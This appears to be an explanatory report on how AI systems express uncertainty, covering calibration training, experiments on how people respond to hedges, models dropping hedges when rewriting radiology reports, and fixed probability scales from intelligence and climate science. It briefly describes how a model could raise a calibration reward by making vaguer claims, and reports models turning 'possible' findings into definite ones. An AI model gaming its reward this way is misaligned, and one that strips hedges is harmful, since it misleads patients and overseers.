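Applying a scoring rule requires knowing whether the answer was right. This is easiest to determine for short questions with an answer key, but even then the marking can be wrong. Damani's team required an exact match on its main set of questions, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong. Such errors would teach a model to be underconfident.

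ConRad's training treats a radiologist's report as the correct answer. If the model reports a small fracture that the radiologist missed, or saw but didn't think worth mentioning, training will lower its confidence in a correct finding. ConRad therefore learns to predict whether its findings would match a radiologist's report, which isn't quite the same as whether they are right about the patient.

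Long texts also need a definition of "correct". One score for a whole report can't show which part is doubtful. Scoring each sentence solves this but can't reveal an omission. A report that accurately describes the heart and ribs but leaves out a collapsed lung could deserve a 10 for every sentence.

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scored sentences in long answers about people, places and other subjects. A language model checked each sentence against Wikipedia or search results and rated its accuracy from 0 to 10. On a set of biographies, one version of the training cut a measure similar to ECE from 24.1% to 4.2%. The method works only where someone has already collected reliable evidence, which is easier to do for facts about famous people than for findings on a patient's X-ray.

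A model can also raise its score by making vague claims. Suppose it could write "pneumonia in the right lower lobe", with a 70% chance of being right, or "an abnormality in the chest", with a 99% chance. Under the balanced reward of p², the first earns 0.49 and the second 0.98. An answer key prevents this in a quiz, because the vague answer doesn't match. In a long report, a checker that tests only whether each sentence is true would reward the vague claim.

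Hedges make claims harder to check. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is nearly always true, so a checker that takes the sentence literally would mark it correct whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The checker has to judge the claim that pneumonia is present and treat the hedge as the stated confidence in that claim.

ConRad's reward doesn't apply to the report's wording, so it doesn't encourage vaguer reports. Zhang and colleagues let the wording change but added a reward for being informative, and found that the answers kept their length and accuracy.

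A radiologist who can see a shadow but not its cause may reasonably write "opacity" instead of "pneumonia". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) and *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describe methods that similarly replace uncertain claims with more general ones, and found that this makes a model's answers more reliable but less detailed. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures both reliability and detail, and trains a model on examples that remove only as many of the least certain details as necessary. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the model's responses contained only verified facts and were still informative, while the comparison methods produced no fully factual responses.

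## How do people respond when an AI system hedges?

Even a perfectly calibrated hedge doesn't help a reader who ignores it. In experiments so far, hedges have made people less willing to accept an AI system's answers, and the effect has been larger for wrong answers than for right ones. But most participants were members of the public answering quiz questions online, and there is very little research on doctors or patients reading hedged reports by AI. A newer problem is that AI models increasingly rewrite medical reports for other readers and often remove the hedges.

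### Right answers and wrong answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowdworkers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers, with their explanations and links, from Microsoft's Copilot and changed little except the opening words. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

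One group saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A final group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's, and how often they were correct:

| Group | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
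|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the columns don't average exactly.)

People who saw first-person hedges accepted far fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, without accepting fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was significantly higher. The improvement with impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the AI, so these results do not establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

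People without AI did best. The AI was wrong half the time, and people who had it mostly stopped checking. Those who saw no hedges reported searching the web for only 19% of the questions, compared with 93% for people without AI. First-person hedges therefore offset most of the harm done by a bad AI system, which is less impressive than improving on what people can do by themselves.

Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so they could also compare hedged and unhedged answers within each group:

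| Type of hedge | Accepted right answers: unhedged | Accepted right answers: hedged | Accepted wrong answers: unhedged | Accepted wrong answers: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | about 93% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Both types of hedge reduced reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones, though only slightly more for impersonal hedges (15 points against 12). This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

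The hedges were random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They must have helped by making people check the answers or think for themselves. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Checking usually confirms a right answer and may expose a wrong one.

These figures also give a rough idea of when a hedge is worthwhile. With an impersonal hedge, people made about 12 fewer correct decisions per 100 right answers and about 15 more per 100 wrong ones. Such a hedge would therefore improve accuracy only if at least about 43% of the hedged answers were wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold is roughly 30%. If an AI system is right 95% of the time and hedges at random, its hedges will do more harm than good. The exact thresholds are uncertain, and people might react differently to a system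 they knew to be reliable, but the calculation shows why a model should hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Doubt about the whole system

First-person hedges also helped people reject wrong answers that had no hedge. People who saw first-person hedges accepted 56% of the wrong answers that sounded confident, while people who never saw a hedge accepted 67%. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people warier of the others. Impersonal hedges had no such effect.

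People's explanations for the hedges fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question. The first-person group was also less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones). One participant called the system "very non-committal". Developers who want people to keep using a product therefore have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though these helped most in this experiment.

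### What people infer from an answer

A model's probabilities can contain useful information that its prose doesn't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information people miss. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which for multiple-choice questions was the probability it gave to its chosen option.

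The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. They were also worse calibrated than the models, on the multiple-choice questions mostly because they overestimated how reliable the answers were.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with the certainty of the phrase, so they understood the phrases in the intended order. But they also trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and trusted a bare statement of the answer and its certainty least. The extra words didn't help them spot mistakes, as the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements,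 a difference that could easily be chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the cases where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that calibrated wording helps. It may understate the benefit, because participants saw matched and mismatched wording mixed together and had no chance to learn that the phrases were reliable.

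However, people's own answers did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on it. Over the whole study, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The people in Kim's experiment could search the web, which probably explains why hedges improved their accuracy. A referring clinician is in a better position than either group because they can examine the patient or order another test.

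### Small changes in wording

Similar phrases can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which also studied how reward models treat hedges, measured how often people relied on answers with different openings in a simulated trivia task. These are some of its results:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
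| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing but are 32 points apart. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the gap may be noise.

People relied on "I'm not sure" answers only 4% of the time, but they agreed with 73% of first-person hedged answers in the medical experiment. One likely reason for the gap is that the measures differ. People can agree with an AI's answer without relying on it, and participants without AI reached the same answer 58% of the time. Another likely reason is that a detailed explanation with links followed each medical hedge. If length makes people more confident, a long explanation may cancel part of the hedge.

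Developers can also show an AI's uncertainty visually. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, some saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. None of these displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, and the diagram also made them check outside sources less. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more.

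People may have treated the unhighlighted words as safe, which could explain the last result. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used estimates that were not very good, to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. Marking a few doubtful words in a wrong answer may make the rest look verified.

### Doctors, patients and repeated use

Controlled experiments on how doctors respond to AI hedges are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from interviews. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany said language models mostly reduced their uncertainty by confirming what they already thought. One described "a false sense of security" when the AI suggested the same thing. Participants also said the models could sound very certain and state their limits only when challenged. This suggests that doctors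 may need hedges most when the AI agrees with them, but interviews can't show whether a hedge would make them reconsider.

It is also unclear whether people assign the same probability to "likely" from an AI as to "likely" from a person. The experiments above had no human adviser for comparison. A simple test would be to give people identical reports, tell half the people that a radiologist wrote them and the other half that an AI did, and ask everyone what percentage they assign to "likely".

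People may interpret an AI's hedges differently from a radiologist's. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in Kim's experiment, 102 thought that the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. But a few thought that it was trying to avoid liability, protect its credibility or seem more human, or that its developers had restricted its medical advice. Someone who believes this has little reason to doubt the answer itself. Critics also accuse radiologists of hedging to avoid liability, but no company programs a radiologist to add caveats.

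These experiments also don't show whether hedges lose their effect with repetition. Kim's participants answered eight questions in one session, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which tested warnings about using language models for health information, showed people its messages only once. In ordinary use, people also see hedges alongside other cues, such as citations. Records of real conversations could capture this, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that they show what users say next and mostly not what they believe or decide.

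How people respond to hedges over time probably depends on how informative the hedges are. The hedged answers from Kim's system were right as often as its confident ones. Somebody who used it every day would eventually notice this and would be right to ignore the hedges, as clinicians ignore a routine "cannot exclude". If the hedged answers were wrong more often, experience could make people pay more attention to the hedges. People might also stop using the system, since they wanted to use it less after seeing first-person hedges.

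### How models interpret the phrases

Hospitals and patients can use language models to summarise reports, so the models now have to interpret hedges as well as write them. Early tests found that they interpret the phrases fairly well. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models assigned probabilities to phrases much as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some English phrases but not others.

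In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability phrases and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% in people's averages and about 96% in the models', where they would add up to 100% if the two words were mirror images.

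The largest difference was for "possible", which corresponded to about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Duan and colleagues likewise found that models often attach much less uncertainty to the word than people do. But the human average is misleading, because people split into two groups, one that takes "possible" to mean close to zero and one that takes it to mean close to 50%. The models' figure matches the second group's and the one in Sloan Kettering's lexicon.

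Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a probability, asked for a phrase to express it, and then asked separately what probability the phrase meant. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance. If a hospital used one of those few to convert probabilities into words and later back again, it would lose most of the information.

These tests mostly used phrases in isolation. In the 2024 study, Belem and Kelly's team asked models how sure a speaker was about a particular statement. Whether the statement was true affected the models' answers much more than people's. If a model had concluded from the rest of a patient's notes that pneumonia was present, it might therefore overstate how sure the radiologist was.

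### Hedges lost in rewriting

Knowing what a hedge means doesn't ensure that a model keeps it. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models rewrite 1,200 extracts from clinical notes, including radiology and pathology reports. The models wrote either a summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. The researchers then checked whether each finding that survived still had the same level of certainty. The ranges cover the three models:

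| Task | Told to preserve uncertainty? | Same level of certainty | Became a definite statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | No | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for a clinician | Yes | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Version for the patient | No | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Version for the patient | Yes | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The models added doubt to only 1% to 2% of the findings. They also left out many findings. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly identified the level of certainty 78% of the time when asked directly, so it could apparently recognize many of the hedges that it failed to keep.

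The table probably exaggerates the problem. About a third of the original phrases were plain negatives such as "no evidence of", and models are unlikely to have often turned these into statements that the disease was present. The scoring may instead have missed hedges and negatives that had been reworded, for example as "the doctors can't be sure". This would affect the patient versions most, because they change the wording most.

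*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a more flexible test, in which a language model compared each original sentence with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. The model's judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual's did. By this measure, five models changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of radiology sentences when paraphrasing them, and 13% to 27% when simplifying them for patients. Four of the five strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. When the original sentence was uncertain, the models made it more certain about 25% to 30% of the time.

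That last figure is closest to the two in five that Du and colleagues found, and is probably more reliable. When Belem and colleagues applied a similar test to the whole findings sections of reports, the models changed only 2% to 5% of the claims. This may be partly because many sentences in a full report contain no hedge. The researchers had not yet checked this version of the test against human judgements.

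Even if a model dropped only 30% of hedges, it would matter to patients. Suppose 100 reports say "possible pneumonia" and 40 of the patients have pneumonia. If the model changes the phrase to "pneumonia" in 30 reports at random, about 18 people will read that they have a disease they don't have.

The errors can also build up if one model summarises another's summary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Using a larger model did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of radiology sentences, compared with 29% for Haiku. Telling models to preserve certainty did not solve the problem either. On scientific findings, this instruction made them about as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it, but they still changed the certainty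 of around 40% of claims.

It isn't clear why models do this. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the scientific claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful link. Training that rewards confident answers is a plausible cause, but they didn't test it. The patient's situation may also matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Jackson and others in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If models do the same with scan results, patients who are anxious or have more serious findings will tend to get less information about uncertainty.

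The usual ways of assessing simplified reports can easily miss when a hedge has been dropped. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review of 38 studies, mainly compared readability scores and ratings from patients, the public and clinicians. "You have pneumonia" is easier to read than "you may have pneumonia, but the scan can't confirm it", and a patient who hasn't seen the original report can't tell that anything is missing.

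## Should AI systems use a fixed list of uncertainty phrases?

Hospitals that adopted certainty lexicons got more consistent wording, but there is little evidence that readers understood it better. An AI assistant could gain more from a list, because its developer can apply it everywhere at once and check thousands of answers. Research on climate reports suggests that the probability each phrase stands for would have to appear right beside it. The case for a list is weakest in subjects where nobody has checked how often the assistant is right.

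### What the list might look like

Here is one possible version:

| Phrase | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| "almost certain" | over 90% |
| "likely" | 60% to 90% |
| "about even" | 40% to 60% |
| "unlikely" | 10% to 40% |
| "very unlikely" | under 10% |

The list centres "likely" on 75% and "unlikely" on 25%, roughly where most of the Philadelphia radiologists put them. It leaves out "cannot exclude", and it leaves out "possible" because some people take it to mean close to zero and others close to 50%.

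A reader would see the range in the sentence itself, as in "The noise is likely (60–90%) a worn wheel bearing." The system would also keep its exact estimate, say 75%, and give it to anyone who asked.

An assistant would mostly use the bottom two phrases for claims the user raised, such as that a mole is cancerous. They make little sense for the assistant's own guesses. OLMo2, for example, named a film's director and called its answer unlikely. An assistant with no good guess should say "I don't know", which needs no percentage.

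Each phrase would apply to one claim that later facts could confirm or refute. In a long answer, the conclusion needs its own phrase because small doubts add up. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power).

### Checking whether the phrases are accurate

To audit the list, somebody would draw a random sample of answers, find out which were true, and publish the results for each phrase. The number of answers they need to check follows from a standard formula:

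margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are true and *n* is the number checked. The true rate falls within this margin of the measured rate about 95% of the time. If answers marked 75% likely are true 75% of the time, checking 100 of them would measure the true rate to within about 8 points, and checking 400 would measure it to within about 4. Halving the margin always takes four times as many answers, so a margin of 1 point would take about 7,200.

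Suppose 48 of 100 "likely" answers turn out to be correct. The true rate is then probably between 38% and 58%, so the assistant has used the word too freely. If 55 of the 100 are correct, the range is 45% to 65%, and the auditor can't be sure whether the assistant has overused the word. If 55% of 400 answers are correct, the range narrows to between 50% and just under 60%, and the assistant fails the audit.

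An average over all subjects can hide serious faults in some of them. Answers marked "likely" might be true 90% of the time in history and 60% of the time for drug doses, and still average 75%. If an auditor splits 400 answers evenly among ten subjects, each subject has only 40 answers and a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A useful audit would need several hundred answers per phrase in every important subject.

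Checking more answers doesn't fix mistakes in the marking. If the marker misjudges 5% of true answers and 5% of false ones, a true rate of 75% will look like 72.5%, which hardly matters. But a true rate of 97% will look like 92%, so the assistant will seem to make more than twice as many mistakes as it does. Auditors would need to mark most carefully the answers described as "almost certain", where mistakes also do the most harm.

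A developer could also pass the audit without giving readers useful information, for example if the assistant marked 50 trivially true claims and 50 coin-flips all as "75% likely". The audit should therefore include the Brier score, which would reveal this, and how often the assistant used each phrase.

### Scales in climate science and intelligence

The idea of a fixed list is older than the radiology lexicons. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described a 1951 report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

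Kent proposed five levels, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). The second-lowest level, "probably not", covered 20% to 40%, so there was no phrase for a 15% chance.

The US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, now have official scales of uncertainty phrases. The intelligence scale below comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the 2015 analytic standards.

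| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| "virtually certain" (IPCC), "almost certain" (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| "extremely likely" | 95–100% | not used |
| "very likely" | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| "likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| "more likely than not" | over 50% | not used |
| "about as likely as not" (IPCC), "roughly even chance" (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| "unlikely" | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| "very unlikely" | 0–10% | 5–20% |
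| "extremely unlikely" | 0–5% | not used |
| "exceptionally unlikely" (IPCC), "almost no chance" (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The two scales define ordinary words differently. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An assistant with its own fixed list would have to convert the terms when it summarised reports from either field, or readers would apply the assistant's definitions to the reports' wording.

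The IPCC's ranges also overlap, since everything "very likely" is also "likely". This is logical, but it makes "likely" hard to check, because "likely" claims that came true 100% of the time would still fit the definition. With separate ranges, like those of the intelligence agencies, reviewers can detect underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

Both organisations treat the strength of the evidence separately from probability. The IPCC has another scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. The distinction matters for an assistant too, because it could give 50% for both a coin toss and an obscure legal question, although more research would help only with the legal question. A short explanation after the uncertainty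 phrase would convey the strength of the evidence better than a second list of phrases.

Some evidence suggests that people can use such a scale accurately. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts attached numerical probabilities to their judgements. The forecasts were well calibrated and separated events that happened from events that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy. The study shows that people can audit forecasts on difficult subjects when the forecasts include numbers. It didn't compare analysts with and without the scale, so we can't tell from it whether the scale made them accurate.

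### Where the numbers should go

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand the IPCC's uncertainty phrases as its scientists intend. They gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also look at the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw the numerical range inside the sentence.

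People's answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", even when people had the table available. Putting the probability ranges in the sentence itself brought their answers closer to the official meanings.

In *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012), Budescu, Por and Broomell repeated the comparison with a sample of the American public. People's interpretations of the words varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, but adding numbers helped people regardless of those views. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages.

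This is the best evidence for designing an AI lexicon, and it counts against defining the phrases in a key at the bottom of the page, as the Boston radiologists did. An AI developer who defined "likely" on a help page would probably achieve even less. The result across languages also partly eases the concern, raised by confidence ratings from speakers of seven languages, that an English list would lose its meaning in translation.

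The experiments were a fairly easy test, though, because someone who reads "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answers 95% may only have copied the number. Budescu's teams measured how well people's answers matched the official definitions, not whether people made better decisions. Some of the drift towards 50% may also come from careless answering, since a careless guess at a phrase that means over 90% will nearly always be too low.

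### Words alone and numbers alone

Even a reader who has learned the list may interpret the same phrase differently depending on the subject. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that people give a phrase a higher probability when it describes a more common event (*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, 1986). A forecast that snow is "likely" therefore conveys a higher probability in January than in October.

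The seriousness of an event also affects how people interpret uncertainty phrases. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor saying that they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness. People thought deafness was more probable, partly because more of them took "possibly" as a tactful way of breaking bad news. An assistant that used "possibly" for the same probability in both cases would therefore be misunderstood in at least one of them.

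Using numbers instead of phrases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Windschitl and Weber (1999) found that context still influenced people's feelings of certainty about an event when an expert had given them a numerical probability (*The interpretation of "likely" depends on the context, but "70%" is 70%—right?*).

Uncertainty phrases can also mislead people who consult more than one adviser. In *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2022), Mislavsky and Gaertig found that people who hear "60%" from two advisers tend to settle near 60%, but people who hear "likely" twice tend to conclude that the event is very likely. That conclusion is reasonable if the advisers have independent evidence. If two chatbots found the same web page, their evidence isn't independent, and a user who asks both may become more confident for no good reason.

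Numbers are also more precise than phrases. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to a few categories like those in Directive 203. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters.

The average loss from rounding is small. If an assistant's estimates are spread evenly between 60% and 90%, and readers take "likely" to mean 75%, the extra Brier cost is the width of the range squared, divided by 12:

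0.30² ÷ 12 = 0.0075

The uncertainty itself adds about 0.18 to the Brier score, or 24 times as much. But these are averages, and in some cases the exact probability changes a decision. Someone who would cancel a trip at a 70% chance of a storm needs to know whether "likely" means 62% or 88%, so the assistant should give its exact number on request.

Numbers alone also have drawbacks. In the studies of language models above, models' phrases were often better calibrated than their stated percentages. A bare "73%" also suggests a precision the estimate may lack, and people can misunderstand what it is a percentage of. In *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what the forecast meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. A word and a range together seem the best default, because the word shows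 which way the assistant leans and the range limits how far a reader can misread it.

### How an assistant differs from a radiologist

Radiologists write for trained readers, about a limited set of diagnoses, and under their own names. A later operation or scan often shows whether they were right. A general assistant doesn't reliably have any of these advantages. Its reader may be a child or a surgeon, the question may be about any subject, and the assistant rarely gets information about the outcome.

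The lack of trained readers may be the least serious of these differences. Doctors disagree about what "likely" means despite their training, so radiology gives little reason to think training would make the numbers unnecessary.

The variety of subjects is a bigger problem. A model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another, as happened with the model that Damani's team trained. If an assistant with this problem wrote "likely (60–90%)" about an unfamiliar subject, the range would make a poor guess look like a measurement. A developer could limit the percentage ranges to subjects that somebody has audited, and have the assistant say on other subjects that it can't put a reliable number on its answer. This rule is sensible but incomplete, since an assistant may not recognise when a question is outside the audited subjects.

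Many answers can never be checked against an outcome. Auditors can run a program or look up a date, but no later test shows whether someone should have left a job. The list shouldn't apply to advice of this kind, though it can apply to factual claims within it, such as how long a job search usually takes. Auditors also have to avoid checking only the easy cases, because an assistant that is reliable on dates may be unreliable on drug interactions.

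An AI assistant can't sign its name to a report or lose a licence. A published audit is a partial substitute, because it gives the system a record that customers and regulators can look up. An audit would be better than a signature in one respect, because it could draw on many more examples of hedging. The 39 radiologists in the Bangkok appendicitis study wrote only 152 indeterminate reports, an average of about four each, which is far too few to judge anyone's hedging. One assistant might write "likely" that often in a few seconds.

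An AI assistant's main advantage over radiologists is consistency. After two years, Boston's abdominal radiologists were still leaving the scale out of most of the reports that needed it. An AI developer can add the ranges automatically and reject any answer that contains a hedge outside the list. That makes the vocabulary uniform, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant picks the right phrase. Models told to preserve uncertainty when rewriting clinical notes often failed to do so.

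The same consistency spreads mistakes further. A radiologist who overuses "likely" affects a few hundred patients, while an assistant that does so affects every user until the developer fixes it. Each new version of the assistant also needs a new audit, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list at least five ChatGPT models released or updated between February and July 2026. One of those updates, in March, was meant to reduce unnecessary caveats. That could be an improvement, but without a record of how often statements using each phrase proved right, outsiders can't tell whether the removed caveats were unnecessary.

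Some users would find the ranges clumsy, and experiments suggest that hedges can make people less willing to use a system. An assistant should therefore use the phrases sparingly. It doesn't need to add "almost certain (over 90%)" when naming the capital of France, but the ranges are worth including when it has real doubt and a mistake would matter to the reader.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

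OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should express doubt whenever that doubt would or should affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. It should use conversational language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them.

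The guidance included sample phrases but didn't tie them to probabilities. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" were for questions where the model had no leading guess. "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" were for guesses with a "decent likelihood of being wrong". Nobody could audit these phrases for calibration, because answers that began "I think" would fit the description whether they were right 55% or 85% of the time.

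OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Here are two invented ways of giving points that both respect it:

| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4 | 4 |
| Hedged and right | 3 | 3 |
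| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −3 |
| Confident and wrong | −4 | −4 |

Under version A, a model does best by answering confidently when it is more than 75% sure, hedging between 25% and 75%, and declining to answer below 25%. Under version B, it does best by answering confidently when it is more than 50% sure and declining to answer below that, so it never does better by hedging. A developer who trained a model on the ranking would have to choose the points, and that choice would determine what a hedge meant, whether or not the developer wrote the meaning down.

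OpenAI has since changed the document at least three times. In December 2025, it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering. On October 29, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer.

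A fixed vocabulary would run against that change, and Newsroom America's account of the revision doesn't mention one. Even if OpenAI added a list, how binding it was would depend on where in the Model Spec it appeared. In 2025, the advice on uncertainty was a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that guidelines are still weak defaults, which a model can set aside based on context without being told to. If the assistant dropped the list whenever a conversation seemed informal, its use of uncertainty phrases would be nearly as hard to audit as it would be with no list.

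Anthropic doesn't fix a vocabulary either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. As Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the constitution includes being "calibrated" as part of honesty. Claude is supposed to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution's seven absolute prohibitions cover things like helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and none concerns wording. For nearly everything else, Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's "holistic judgment and character".

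Both companies have reasons to prefer judgement to rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. With a short list of phrases, a model would still have to judge how probable a claim is, whether the doubt is worth mentioning and how to explain it. The list would only fix the meaning of words like "likely", which a model can't settle for its readers through good judgement.

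A list would also make it easier for outsiders to check the companies' promises. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers publish test results for each behaviour they have promised, or explain why they haven't tested it. It lists "Express uncertainty" as one part of the promise to be honest. OpenAI already has tests for how well its models follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says they cover honesty, factuality and style, among other things. Such tests can check whether a model wrote "I think" when it should have had doubts. To check whether its "I think" answers were right often enough, OpenAI would first have to decide how often they should be right.
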